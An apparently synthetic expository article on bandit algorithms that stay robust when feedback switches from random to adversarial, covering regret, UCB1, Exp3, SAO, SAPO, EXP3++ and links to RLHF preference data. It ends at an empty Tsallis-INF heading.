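# Learning algorithms that detect when their feedback has switched from benign to adversarial

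## Learning from feedback: bandits, regret and preference data

Online learning algorithms make a series of decisions, adjusting each one to the feedback on earlier ones. For example, a website might try out several headlines and shift its traffic to the one readers click most. If the clicks come from ordinary readers with stable tastes, a modest sample is enough to find the best headline. But if a competitor pays people to click on a worse one, an algorithm that relies on its early data may get stuck on that headline. Since 2012, researchers have built algorithms that learn nearly as fast as possible from honest random feedback and still lose little when someone manipulates it, without being told which kind of feedback they are getting. Some of these algorithms test for a switch from honest to manipulated feedback, while others adapt without a test.

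Chatbot training raises a similar worry, because developers shape a model's behaviour with people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and some of those judgements may be planted or dishonest. Most of the theory, though, concerns the bandit problem, which is much simpler.

### The bandit problem

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among K options, called arms, over T rounds. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. The statistician William Thompson, who studied the problem in 1933, had clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must decide which treatment the next patient gets. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, the standard survey, set out each round as follows:

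1. The learner chooses an arm, possibly at random.
2. At the same time, the environment sets a reward between 0 and 1 for every arm.
3. The learner receives and sees the reward of the arm it chose. The other rewards stay hidden.

Because of the hidden rewards, the learner must sometimes choose an arm that looks worse, only to find out whether it really is.

Under benign (or stochastic) feedback, the environment draws each arm's rewards independently from a fixed probability distribution for that arm. The gap Δ of an inferior arm is the best arm's mean reward minus that arm's. Under adversarial feedback, the rewards may follow any sequence. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi picture a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout at every moment. The definition includes both malicious feedback and ordinary drift, such as when readers' tastes change with the news.

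An oblivious adversary fixes all rewards before the first round, while an adaptive adversary reacts to the learner's past choices. The distinction matters only if the learner randomises, because an adversary who knows a deterministic learner's rule can work out its choices in advance. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies an even stronger attacker, who sees the arm chosen in the current round before altering its reward, so randomising no longer helps.

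### Regret

Total reward is a poor measure of a learner, because in a rigged casino every machine may pay badly. The usual measure is regret, which compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight. Write x(i, t) for the reward of arm i in round t, and a(t) for the arm the learner chose. Then

regret = maxᵢ Σₜ x(i, t) − Σₜ x(a(t), t).

Ito (2024), in *An introduction to regret analysis*, describes a gambler who copies one friend's bet in each horse race. The gambler loses 27.8 in total and the luckiest friend loses 20.3, so the regret is the difference, 7.5. Ito counts losses, but a loss is one minus a reward, so the regret is the same with either measure. In the bandit version, the gambler sees only the ticket of the friend copied in each race, and so cannot calculate the regret even after the last race. A learner with bandit feedback never observes its own regret, which is one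 reason detecting manipulation is hard.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average shortfall per round against the best arm shrinks towards zero. Linear regret, which grows in proportion to T, means the learner has failed to learn. Regret is harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary, which might have set different rewards if the learner had played one arm throughout. The best arm's total is calculated from the rewards that were actually set, so it may not match what the learner would have earned by always playing that arm.

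Many theorems bound a weaker quantity, the pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the arm that is best in expectation:

pseudo-regret = maxᵢ E[ Σₜ x(i, t) − Σₜ x(a(t), t) ].

For example, suppose a learner chooses between two fair coins. Neither is better, so the pseudo-regret is zero whatever the learner does. After T flips, however, one coin will be ahead by roughly √T by chance alone, and that lead counts as regret for a learner that chose the other coin. Chance differences of this size would hide the much smaller quantities studied in the theory of benign feedback. In that theory, the pseudo-regret is the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times the expected number of times the learner chooses it.

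### Reported and true rewards

So far the reward the learner sees has also been the reward that counts, but under corruption the two can differ. In the protocol of *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019), nature draws a true reward for every arm, an adversary sees these rewards and alters them, and the learner then chooses an arm and sees only its altered reward.

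Suppose readers click headline A 50% of the time and headline B 40% of the time, but fake clicks raise B's recorded rate to 60%. A learner that always shows B has about zero regret on the recorded clicks. On real clicks, it loses an average of 0.1 clicks per round compared with always showing A, so its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

Papers differ on which of these they bound. Gupta and colleagues measure the learner against the true means. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) does the same for a related problem, defining regret on the clean rewards only. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) defines regret on the feedback after corruption. The corruption budget, roughly the total amount of alteration, limits how much the two can differ, so the choice of definition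 matters little when the budget is small but determines whether a guarantee is useful when it is large.

### UCB1: fast under benign feedback

UCB1 (2002) is the usual algorithm when feedback is benign. For each arm, it adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to the average reward so far, where t is the current round and n is the number of times the learner has chosen that arm. It then chooses the arm with the highest sum. This sum is an optimistic estimate because it exceeds the arm's true mean with high probability. An arm can score highly because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely chosen it. Choosing it makes sense either way, since the learner earns a good reward or finds out that the estimate was too high.

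The logarithm in UCB1's guarantee comes from the bonus. Once the learner has tried an inferior arm about 8 ln T / Δ² times, the bonus has fallen to half the gap Δ, and only an unusually misleading run of rewards can make the learner choose that arm again. Each try adds Δ to the regret on average, so the arm contributes about 8 ln T / Δ. For this bonus, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's bound is 8 ln T / Δ + 2 for each inferior arm. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that the order cannot be improved, because any algorithm that does reasonably well on every benign problem must have regret of at least order log T.

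UCB1 makes no random choices, so an adversary who knows its rule can simulate it in advance and choose the rewards accordingly. With two arms, the adversary gives reward 0 to the arm UCB1 will choose in each round and reward 1 to the other. After T rounds, UCB1 has a total reward of 0. The two arms' totals add up to T, so at least one arm has a total of T/2 or more, and the regret is at least T/2. The same construction works against every deterministic learner.

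### Exp3: safe against any sequence

Exp3 (exponential weights for exploration and exploitation) chooses an arm at random in each round, using probabilities that it updates after every round. An adversary who knows the algorithm can compute these probabilities but cannot predict which arm will be drawn.

To update the list, Exp3 needs an estimate of every arm's reward, including those it did not see. It uses importance weighting: divide the observed reward by the probability of having chosen that arm, and enter zero for all the others. If an arm has reward x and the learner chooses it with probability p, the expected value of the estimate is

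p · (x / p) + (1 − p) · 0 = x.

So the estimate is unbiased. If an arm has reward 0.6 and the learner chooses it one time in five, the estimate is 3 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. This calculation is the same whether x is drawn at random or picked to mislead, so the method works on arbitrary sequences. However, the variance of the estimate grows like 1/p, so estimates for rarely chosen arms are very noisy.

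Exp3 adds up each arm's estimates and chooses the arm with probability proportional to an exponential of its total, so arms with good records are chosen most often. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse a version that uses losses and has pseudo-regret of at most √(2TK ln K) on any sequence. The same bound holds for expected regret against an oblivious adversary. For adaptive adversaries, they use a variant called Exp3.P, which adds a small bias to the estimates and makes some choices uniformly at random. Its expected regret is of the same order.

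Apart from the logarithm, this too is close to the best possible. Among K arms, at least one gets no more than T/K tries. That is too few to reliably distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + √(K/T), and missing the better coin for T rounds gives a regret of T · √(K/T) = √(KT). Since the argument uses ordinary coin flips, regret of order √(KT) is unavoidable even under benign feedback when the gap is this small. Under adversarial feedback, the learner loses the chance to get lower regret when the gap is large.

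### One algorithm for both

Take two arms with a gap of 0.1. Leaving out constants, and using natural logarithms, the guarantees compare as follows.

| | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| log T / Δ (UCB1, benign feedback) | 138 | 184 |
| √(KT) (Exp3, any sequence) | 1,414 | 14,142 |
| Always choosing the worse arm | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

The constants matter more than they appear to from the table. With them included, the bounds for a million rounds are fairly close, at about 1,107 for UCB1 and 1,665 for Exp3. At a hundred million rounds they are about 1,476 and 16,651, so UCB1's logarithmic bound is clearly better. But if UCB1 runs for a million rounds and the feedback turns out to be adversarial, the loss can reach 500,000.

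Exp3 in its original form mixes in some uniformly random choice, so its regret grows like √T even when the feedback is benign, while UCB1's regret is linear in the worst case. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) showed in *The best of both worlds* that a single algorithm can keep regret near √T on every sequence and near a power of log T when the rewards are random. They described the difficulty as a tradeoff between attack and defence, because an algorithm that commits quickly to the arm that looks best gains a lot from benign feedback but is easy for an adversary to exploit. Their algorithm, SAO, checks as it runs whether the rewards still look random. Researchers now use "best-of-both-worlds" for any algorithm that has near-optimal regret under both kinds of feedback without knowing in advance which kind it will get.

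### Learning from people's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF drove the early success of ChatGPT. As of 2026, it is one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

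Preference data consists of comparisons between answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to reply to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The other suggests telling the professor you were busy. The rater prefers the first answer, which is more polite, and the dataset records the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

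To turn such records into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that A beats B to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give each side an even chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the higher scorer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces the score. Training makes the recorded winners as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P(winner beats loser) over the dataset.

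Under this loss, the gradient of one comparison with respect to the score difference has magnitude equal to one minus the probability the model already gave the recorded winner. If the model scores A above B by 3, an honest label for A produces a gradient of magnitude 0.05, while a flipped label produces one of magnitude 0.95 in the opposite direction. Comparisons that contradict what the model has learned therefore have the most influence, and the loss has no term that distinguishes honest ones from false ones.

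In the last step, the language model (the "policy", in reinforcement learning terms) writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers. A penalty with weight β grows as the model moves away from its starting point. InstructGPT, an early and influential case, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

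Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving for an answer's score r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for that answer to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, leaving a Bradley-Terry formula containing only the two models' probabilities, so developers can fit the language model directly to the comparisons. Lambert reports that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning but remains popular because it is much simpler to run.

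Training methods also differ in when they collect comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only a dataset collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which can collect more comparisons adaptively during training. The word "online" is ambiguous here, because a model may write new answers throughout training while the reward model that scores them was trained on old comparisons. Bandit theory is concerned with whether new human judgements arrive during training.

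Lambert notes that RLHF usually has the structure of a bandit problem, because each prompt gets one complete answer and one reward, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt.

| Bandit problem | Training against a reward model | Collecting comparisons online |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | A possible answer to the prompt | A pair of possible answers |
| Round | One prompt, one answer, one score | One prompt, two answers, one judgement |
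| Reward | The reward model's score | Which answer won |

The bandit model fits preference training only loosely in several ways. The number of possible answers is enormous, and the best one changes with the prompt. When raters supply only a winner, the closest match is a dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two arms and sees which one won. In offline RLHF and offline DPO, the bandit model mostly doesn't apply, because every label exists before training starts and the learner doesn't choose which answers people judge.

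The distinction between reported and true rewards applies more directly to preference data. The label in the dataset is the reported reward. The true reward is what an honest rater would have preferred, which is what developers want the finished model to satisfy. An attacker who relabels comparisons, or a rater who misstates a preference, changes the reported rewards but not the true ones, so a model can fit its dataset very well and still have learned the wrong preferences.

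## Testing whether feedback still looks random, and what the test costs

SAO (Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal) starts by treating its feedback as benign and settles on the arm that looks better. If the rewards stop looking random, it switches permanently to an adversarial algorithm. This change is hard to detect because an adversary can hide good rewards on an arm that looked bad early on, as Bubeck explains in *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019). The learner has to keep playing that arm to detect them, but logarithmic regret allows only about log T plays of an inferior arm.

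### SAO with two arms

Bubeck and Slivkins first present a simplified version of their algorithm for two arms and an oblivious adversary. It keeps two averages for each arm. The plain average is the mean reward the learner received from that arm. The weighted average is the sum of importance-weighted reward estimates, like those in Exp3, divided by the number of rounds so far. Under benign feedback, both approach the arm's mean reward. Under adversarial feedback, they can diverge because the plain average covers only the rounds in which the learner played the arm, while the weighted average estimates the arm's average reward over all rounds.

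The thresholds all contain a confidence constant c of order log T, large enough that chance alone almost never pushes an estimate across one. The algorithm then has three stages:

1. Exploration: the learner picks each arm with probability 1/2. After a minimum number of rounds, it stops at the first round t in which the two weighted averages differ by at least 24c/√t. Write τ for the length of this stage, and let arm 1 be the arm that is ahead.
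2. Exploitation: in round t, the learner plays arm 2 with probability τ/(2t) and arm 1 otherwise. After every round it checks a gap condition and an agreement condition.
3. Adversarial stage: as soon as either condition fails, the learner switches to Exp3.P and runs it for all the remaining rounds.

The gap condition requires arm 1's weighted average to exceed arm 2's by between 8c/√τ and 40c/√τ. The agreement condition requires each arm's plain and weighted averages to differ by at most 6c/√t for arm 1 and 6c/√τ for arm 2.

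The probability of playing arm 2, τ/(2t), starts at 1/2, so the transition from exploration to exploitation is smooth. It then falls as t grows, but the algorithm still plays arm 2 about 0.35τ times between rounds t and 2t, however large t is. That is enough to keep arm 2's weighted average within 3c/√τ of its true value with high probability. Over the whole run, the number of these plays grows only as τ log T.

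The lower limit in the gap condition keeps the learner from staying with the wrong arm. The errors in the two weighted averages add up to less than 6c/√τ, so while the measured difference is at least 8c/√τ, arm 1 has the higher total so far. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 0.5 in every round, while arm 2 gives 0 during exploration and 1 from then on. Ignoring noise, exploration ends at round τ, when 24c/√τ equals 0.5, so the lower limit of 8c/√τ is about 0.17. Arm 2's average over all rounds then rises as 1 − τ/t. The difference falls to 0.17 at round 1.5τ and SAO switches, before arm 2's total overtakes arm 1's at round 2τ.

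The upper limit deals with the opposite change. If arm 1's rewards jumped after exploration, every further play of arm 2 would add more regret than the resampling schedule allows for.

The agreement condition is necessary because the gap condition uses only weighted averages, which estimate the rewards the arms offered, while regret also depends on the rewards the learner received. The learner plays arm 1 half the time early on and almost always later. An adversary who knows the algorithm can exploit this by giving arm 1 high rewards early and low rewards later, so that the learner misses many of the high ones. Arm 1's plain average then falls below its weighted average.

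### What an adversary can do while passing the tests

SAO's adversarial guarantee is based on a calculation showing that rewards satisfying both conditions cannot cause much regret, however they were generated. The guarantee therefore holds even though SAO never establishes that its feedback is benign.

During exploitation, arm 1 has the higher total, so the regret up to round t is arm 1's total minus the learner's. Bubeck and Slivkins split this by the arm the learner played:

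- On plays of arm 1, the average shortfall is the difference between arm 1's average over all rounds and the average the learner received from it. Estimation error accounts for at most 3c/√t and the agreement condition allows another 6c/√t. With at most t such plays, the total is no more than 9c√t.
- On plays of arm 2, the average shortfall is at most 3c/√t from estimation error, 40c/√τ from the gap condition and 6c/√τ from the agreement condition, so no more than 49c/√τ altogether. There are of order τ log T such plays, which gives a total of order c√τ log T.

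Since c is of order log T and τ is at most T, the sum is of order √T log² T. If a condition fails, Exp3.P adds about √T regret from that point. If exploration never ends, the two arms have nearly equal averages over the whole run, so choosing between them at random adds little regret.

Under benign feedback, exploration ends when τ is of order (c/Δ)². The two conditions then hold for the rest of the run with high probability, and the learner plays the worse arm about τ log T times. Each of these plays adds Δ to the regret, so the total is of order log³ T / Δ.

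The full algorithm handles K arms and adaptive adversaries. Instead of having separate exploration and exploitation stages, it starts with every arm active and deactivates arms one at a time as they fall behind. A deactivated arm's probability then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the learner goes on testing it. With Δ as the smallest gap, the bounds are

- benign feedback: pseudo-regret of order K log K · log² T / Δ;
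- adversarial feedback: expected regret of order √(KT) · log K · log^(3/2) T.

Both bounds also have versions that hold with high probability, which turns out to matter for the comparison with later algorithms.

SAO detects departures from a fixed random pattern. Fake clicks that hold headline B's recorded click rate at 60% from the first round therefore pass every test. This does not contradict the guarantee, which concerns regret on reported rewards. Ordinary drift, however, can fail a test even when no one has tampered with the feedback.

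### How slow the simplified version is

A problem with two arms, a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds is very easy. If the confidence constant is just ln T, about 13.8, exploration ends when 24 × 13.8 / √t falls to 0.5, at about round 440,000.

By then the learner has played the worse arm about 220,000 times. The resampling schedule adds about 180,000 plays of that arm in the remaining rounds, so the learner's regret is roughly 200,000. Picking arms at random throughout would give a regret of 250,000. UCB1's regret bound for the same problem is about 223, and Exp3's is still 1,665.

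This calculation underestimates how long SAO explores. Bubeck and Slivkins set the constant at 12 ln T, which makes exploration 144 times longer, or about 63 million rounds. Exploration would therefore not finish in a run of a million rounds.

The full algorithm's explicit bound is no better at this scale. For the same problem and a 1% chance of failure, it is more than 4 million, although no learner could lose more than 500,000. The actual regret may be far below the bound, and Bubeck and Slivkins did not try to optimise the constants. They call the result a theoretical proof of concept and say a practical solution may require new algorithms.

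### SAPO: many unreliable tests

On benign feedback, SAO's regret grows like log² T, while UCB1's grows like log T. The extra logarithm comes from testing reliably whether the feedback is still benign. A test that is almost never wrong needs about log T / Δ² plays of the inferior arm. The adversary might improve that arm at any time, so the learner has to repeat the test each time the number of elapsed rounds doubles, which happens about log T times.

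Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, avoid the logarithmic factor by using fewer plays per test. Their algorithm, SAPO (Stochastic and Adversarial Pseudo-Optimal), uses only about 1/Δ² plays, which makes each test much less reliable. Its probability of error stays the same however long the run is.

When an arm falls clearly behind, SAPO puts it on a list of bad arms and freezes its estimated mean and an estimate g of its gap. It then tests the arm in a series of phases. The longer the phase, the lower the probability of playing the arm in each round, so every full phase has the same expected number of plays, about 1,300/g². What happens next depends on the arm's rewards:

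- If the arm earns clearly more than its frozen mean predicts, the test is positive. SAPO ends the phase, adds one to the arm's count and makes the next phase half as long, down to a minimum length.
- If the phase runs to its full length without a positive test, SAPO makes the next phase twice as long.

SAPO classifies the arm as non-random only when its count reaches about 15 log(T/δ), where δ is a small failure probability that the user sets. It then switches to Exp3.P, as SAO does.

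A benign arm tests positive in at most 21% of its phases. When an arm has improved by enough to matter, the test misses it at most 4% of the time. A single test with a 21% false positive rate is too unreliable for an irreversible decision, so SAPO requires a set number of positive tests before it classifies an arm as non-benign. The total number of phases is at most log₂ T plus twice this required count, so a benign arm would have to test positive in nearly half its phases to be misclassified. The probability of that is of order δ/T. For a million rounds and δ = 1/T, the required count is 415.

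Because the learner waits for so many positive tests, it keeps losing after an arm has improved. Auer and Chiang offset these losses with negative regret. Regret against an arm is negative when the learner has earned more than that arm, as it normally has for an arm on the bad list. Each round the arm performs as predicted, the learner earns at least g more than the arm does.

In a phase planned to last ℓ rounds, an arm that improves earns on average at most about 0.21gℓ more than predicted before the phase ends, even allowing for missed tests. If the phase runs to its full length, the learner's lead over the predicted rewards reaches gℓ, which more than covers that amount. SAPO doubles the planned length, and with it the possible loss in the next phase, only after a phase runs to its full length. A positive test halves both. The learner can therefore reach a long, risky phase only by first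 building up a surplus in shorter ones. Adding up all the phases, Auer and Chiang find that the expected loss against a bad arm before the switch is of order K log T / g.

SAPO's pseudo-regret under benign feedback is of order log T / Δ for each inferior arm, the same order as UCB1's. Under adversarial feedback it is of order K√(T log T), and Auer and Chiang say that a better analysis would reduce the factor K to √K.

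SAPO's advantage over SAO depends on knowing T, the length of the run, in advance. Seldin and Lugosi point out in *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017) that the switch to the adversarial algorithm is irreversible, so the learner needs T to decide how much evidence to require before switching. If T is unknown, the usual remedy is the doubling trick, which runs the algorithm for a guessed length, then restarts it with twice the guess. Restarting raises SAPO's benign regret to order log² T / Δ, so its dependence on T is no better than SAO's.

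The constants are large here too. With an estimated gap of 0.5, the algorithm plays the bad arm about 5,200 times in each full phase. Researchers have mostly stopped building algorithms that switch after a test. The University of Washington lecture notes *Best of both worlds*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, describe the approach as "old, usually deprecated", and Tsallis-INF, a later algorithm, achieves similar guarantees without tests.

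### The Auer–Chiang lower bound

SAPO's adversarial guarantee covers only pseudo-regret, whereas SAO's covers expected regret and holds with high probability. Auer and Chiang proved that this weakening is unavoidable for any learner with low enough regret on benign feedback, whether or not it uses tests.

1. Start with a benign problem in which arm 1 always pays 1/2 and arm 2 pays 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. The gap is 1/8. Suppose the learner's pseudo-regret on such problems is at most A log T for some constant A. Each play of arm 2 costs 1/8 on average, so the learner plays it at most 8A log T times in expectation.

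2. Divide the run into phases, each three times as long as the one before, starting with a phase of T^α rounds for some α below 1. The number of phases is of order log T.

3. With order log T plays spread over order log T phases, there must be a phase in which the expected number of plays of arm 2 is at most a constant. The adversary can find this phase in advance from the learner's rule.

4. From the start of that phase, the adversary raises arm 2's probability of paying 1 from 3/8 to 5/8. The phase is more than twice as long as all the earlier ones together, so by its end arm 2 has made up its earlier deficit and has a higher total than arm 1.

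5. The learner notices only if its few plays of arm 2 look different from before, and by bad luck they may not. For example, suppose it plays arm 2 sixteen times and wins six, exactly the old rate. Those results are about an eighth as likely at the new rate as at the old one. With a constant number of plays, the probability of seeing nothing unusual is also a constant, however large T is.

6. If the learner misses the change, it mostly stays with arm 1 for the whole phase and ends with regret of order T^α.

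The same argument works when benign regret is of order (log T)^β for any β below 2. The critical phase then contains about (log T)^(β−1) plays, and for any ε above zero, the probability of missing the change is at least of order T^(−ε) once T is large enough. At β = 2, the number of plays in each phase grows like log T, which is enough to reduce this probability to a fixed negative power of T, so the argument fails. SAO's benign regret bound is of order (log T)^2.

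Against an oblivious adversary, the theorem rules out a guarantee that regret stays near √T with probability around 1 − 1/T. It does not rule out low expected regret, because a learner that notices the change plays arm 1 while arm 1 is better and arm 2 afterwards, so it can finish ahead of either arm played throughout. For example, if one run in 50 ends 20,000 behind the best arm and the other 49 end 1,000 ahead of it, the average regret is −580.

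An adaptive adversary can take those gains away by counting how often the learner plays arm 2 in the critical phase and lowering arm 2's rewards again if the count exceeds a set limit. A learner that explores enough to notice the improvement then gains almost nothing from it, while one that misses it still loses heavily. Expected regret is therefore at least of order T^(α−ε), which is almost linear in T if we take α close to 1 and ε close to 0.

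Pseudo-regret stays low even here, because it compares the learner with the same arm in every run. Suppose the learner misses the improvement in 5% of runs and finishes those runs 50,000 behind arm 2. In the other 95%, the adversary withdraws the improvement, and arm 2 finishes 100,000 behind the learner. Arm 1 finishes about level with the learner in every run. Expected regret uses the best arm of each run, so it is 0.05 × 50,000 = 2,500. Pseudo-regret is the larger of the learner's average shortfalls against the two arms. The shortfall is 0.05 × 50,000 − 0.95 × 100,000 = −92,500 against arm 2 and about zero against arm 1, so pseudo-regret is about zero.

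The table shows which guarantees one algorithm can combine, with "near √T" allowing for extra logarithmic factors.

| Pseudo-regret under benign feedback | Guarantee under adversarial feedback | Can one algorithm have both? |
|---|---|---|
| Order log T | Pseudo-regret near √T, adaptive adversary | Yes (SAPO) |
| Order log T | Expected regret near √T, oblivious adversary | Yes (SAPO) |
| Order (log T)^β with β < 2 | Regret near √T except with probability about 1/T, oblivious adversary | No |
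| Order (log T)^β with β < 2 | Expected regret near √T, adaptive adversary | No |
| Order log² T | Regret near √T in expectation and with high probability, adaptive adversary | Yes (SAO) |

A bound on pseudo-regret allows a rare but very large loss, so it gives someone who will run the algorithm only once weak protection against an adversary who reacts.

However, the theorem applies only as T grows without limit. Its proof requires T to exceed a threshold that depends on the learner's benign guarantee. For a learner with UCB1's guarantee, about 64 log T at this gap, the lower bound on expected regret exceeds √T only when log T is more than about 72,000. So the proof shows that no analysis can establish the forbidden combinations for all T, but it does not quantify the risk in a run of a million rounds.

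### Picking the best arm at the end

In best-arm identification, the learner has T rounds to try the arms and must then name the best one. Regret during those rounds doesn't matter, only the probability of naming the wrong arm. For example, a website might test headlines for a week, accept whatever clicks it gets, and then choose one headline to keep. Under adversarial feedback, the best arm is the one with the highest total reward over the T rounds.

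In *Best of both worlds*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018) showed that no learner can in general be optimal under both benign and adversarial feedback. Their 2026 version corrects errors in the proof and comes with computer-checked proofs of the main results, written in Lean 4.

Against an oblivious adversary, the best strategy is simply to play arms uniformly at random and then name the one with the highest importance-weighted total. Under benign feedback, this wastes rounds on weak arms. Algorithms such as Successive Rejects drop those arms early and spend the remaining rounds on the close contenders. But an adversary can make the best arm look poor at the start, so that these algorithms drop it.

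Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by a number H, with the probability of error falling roughly like e^(−T/H). A larger H means that the learner needs more rounds. Rank the arms from best to worst, write Δₖ for the gap of the arm in place k, and let Δ₁ equal Δ₂, the smallest gap. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

- for the best algorithms under benign feedback alone, H is the largest value of k/Δₖ²;
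- for uniform play, H is K/Δ₁²;
- for a learner that must also be safe against an adversary, H under benign feedback is the largest value of k/(Δ₁Δₖ).

The formula for the safe learner always lies between the other two. The paper calculates all three for several test problems, four of which appear here.

| Test problem | Arms | Benign feedback alone | Safe against an adversary | Uniform play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
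| All inferior arms equally bad | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Means falling in equal steps | 15 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 24,000 |
| Two good arms and 18 bad ones | 20 | 5,000 | 7,692 | 50,000 |
| Gaps growing like the square root of rank | 100 | 3,200 | 22,627 | 160,000 |

So protecting against adversarial feedback doesn't make the first two problems harder, at least at this level of precision. With square-root gaps and 100 arms, it multiplies the difficulty by about seven.

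Like Auer and Chiang's, the proof relies on finding an arm that the learner rarely plays at a critical time. It compares a benign problem, in which this arm is slightly better than all the others throughout, with an adversarial one. In the adversarial problem, the arm is clearly worse for a short initial stretch, then has the same distribution as in the benign problem. The stretch is just long enough for a different arm to have the highest total at the end.

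The learner can tell the two problems apart only from its plays of the arm during the initial stretch, and there are few of them. A learner that almost always names this arm in the benign problem, where it is the right answer, will therefore often name it in the adversarial problem too. More exactly, for every learner and every large enough T, there is a benign problem such that if the learner's error on it is at most e^(−2048T/H)/64, with H taken from the formula for a safe learner, then its error on some adversarial sequence is at least 1/16.

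The factor of 2,048 makes the theorem's bound loose. For square-root gaps, the theorem contradicts the best benign error rate only when the number of arms is very large, roughly in the billions if the published rates are taken literally. The sevenfold disadvantage for 100 arms therefore comes from comparing formulas, and the theorem does not prove that every safe learner must have it.

An algorithm can still achieve nearly everything the theorem allows. P1, an algorithm by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, ranks the arms in every round by their importance-weighted totals. It is half as likely to play the second arm as the top arm, a third as likely to play the third, and so on. With 100 arms, the top arm gets about 19% of the plays and the last arm about 0.19%, compared with 1% each under uniform play.

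Because P1 never drops an arm, an adversary cannot eliminate the best arm by hiding its rewards early on. P1's adversarial guarantee is worse than that of uniform play only by a factor of about log K in H. Playing the leading arms more often makes their estimates more precise, which improves the ranking and directs more plays to the arms that are actually close to the best. Under benign feedback, P1's H matches the formula for a safe learner up to a factor of about log² K.

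P1 does not test whether the feedback is random. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues considered such tests and found that they fail for the same reason that causes difficulty in the rest of the analysis, because estimates for rarely played arms are too noisy. P1 also does not correct for corruption. If fake clicks put the wrong headline on top over the whole week, that headline is by definition the best arm and the correct answer for P1 to return.

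## Adapting without a test

SAO and SAPO start with an algorithm for benign feedback and switch to an adversarial one if needed. A second line of research starts with an algorithm that already handles any feedback sequence and tries to lower its regret when the feedback is benign. These algorithms never classify the feedback as benign or adversarial, and the two main ones, EXP3++ and Tsallis-INF, don't need T in advance.

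### EXP3++: exploring to measure the gaps

Seldin and Slivkins (2014), in *One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, pioneered this approach with EXP3++. Exp3 keeps its guarantee if the learner adds a limited amount of exploration, and EXP3++ spends that allowance on measuring the gaps. In round t it computes Exp3's exponential weights as usual, then reserves for each arm a minimum probability equal to the smallest of three numbers:

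- 1/(2K);
- ½√(ln K / (Kt));
- an exploration rate that depends on the arm's estimated gap.

The second number preserves the adversarial guarantee by keeping the average number of exploratory plays over T rounds and K arms to at most √(KT ln K). The regret on any sequence is therefore at most 4√(KT ln K), however bad the gap estimates are. This is twice the bound for a version of Exp3 that doesn't know T.

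The third number is meant for benign feedback, where an inferior arm should be played in round t with probability about 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds this adds up to about ln T / Δ² plays, the same order as for UCB1. Playing the arm more often would add regret, and playing it less often would leave too high a chance of misidentifying the best arm.

This rate yields too little data to estimate Δ from importance-weighted losses. With a gap of 0.1, the arms' total losses differ by about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, but the standard deviation of the estimated difference can be about 700. Seldin and Slivkins compensated by exploring more. Their bound on regret under benign feedback was of order ln³ T / Δ, plus a constant of order Δe^(1/Δ²), which exceeds 10^42 for a gap of 0.1.

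Seldin and Lugosi estimated the gaps from plain averages instead. To estimate an arm's gap, they take its lowest plausible mean loss and subtract the highest plausible mean loss of the arm that looks best. This estimate is almost never above the true gap and, after enough rounds, is usually at least half of it. The exploration rate is 256 ln t / t, divided by the square of the estimated gap. This removes the huge constant and one logarithm. The remaining extra logarithm comes from the factor ln t, which keeps the gap estimates reliable. Summing ln t / t over T rounds gives about ½ ln² T, so benign regret is of order ln² T / Δ.

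With these constants, the benefit arrives very late. For two arms with a gap of 0.5, the third number drops below the second only after about 6 billion rounds. Until then, EXP3++ explores at the maximum rate. This exploration adds at most about 294 to the regret over a million rounds, but the added regret grows like √T.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) groups EXP3++ with the detect-and-switch algorithms. Seldin and Lugosi stress that EXP3++ has a single mode of operation. That seems the better description, because its statistics only adjust how much it explores.

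### Tsallis-INF

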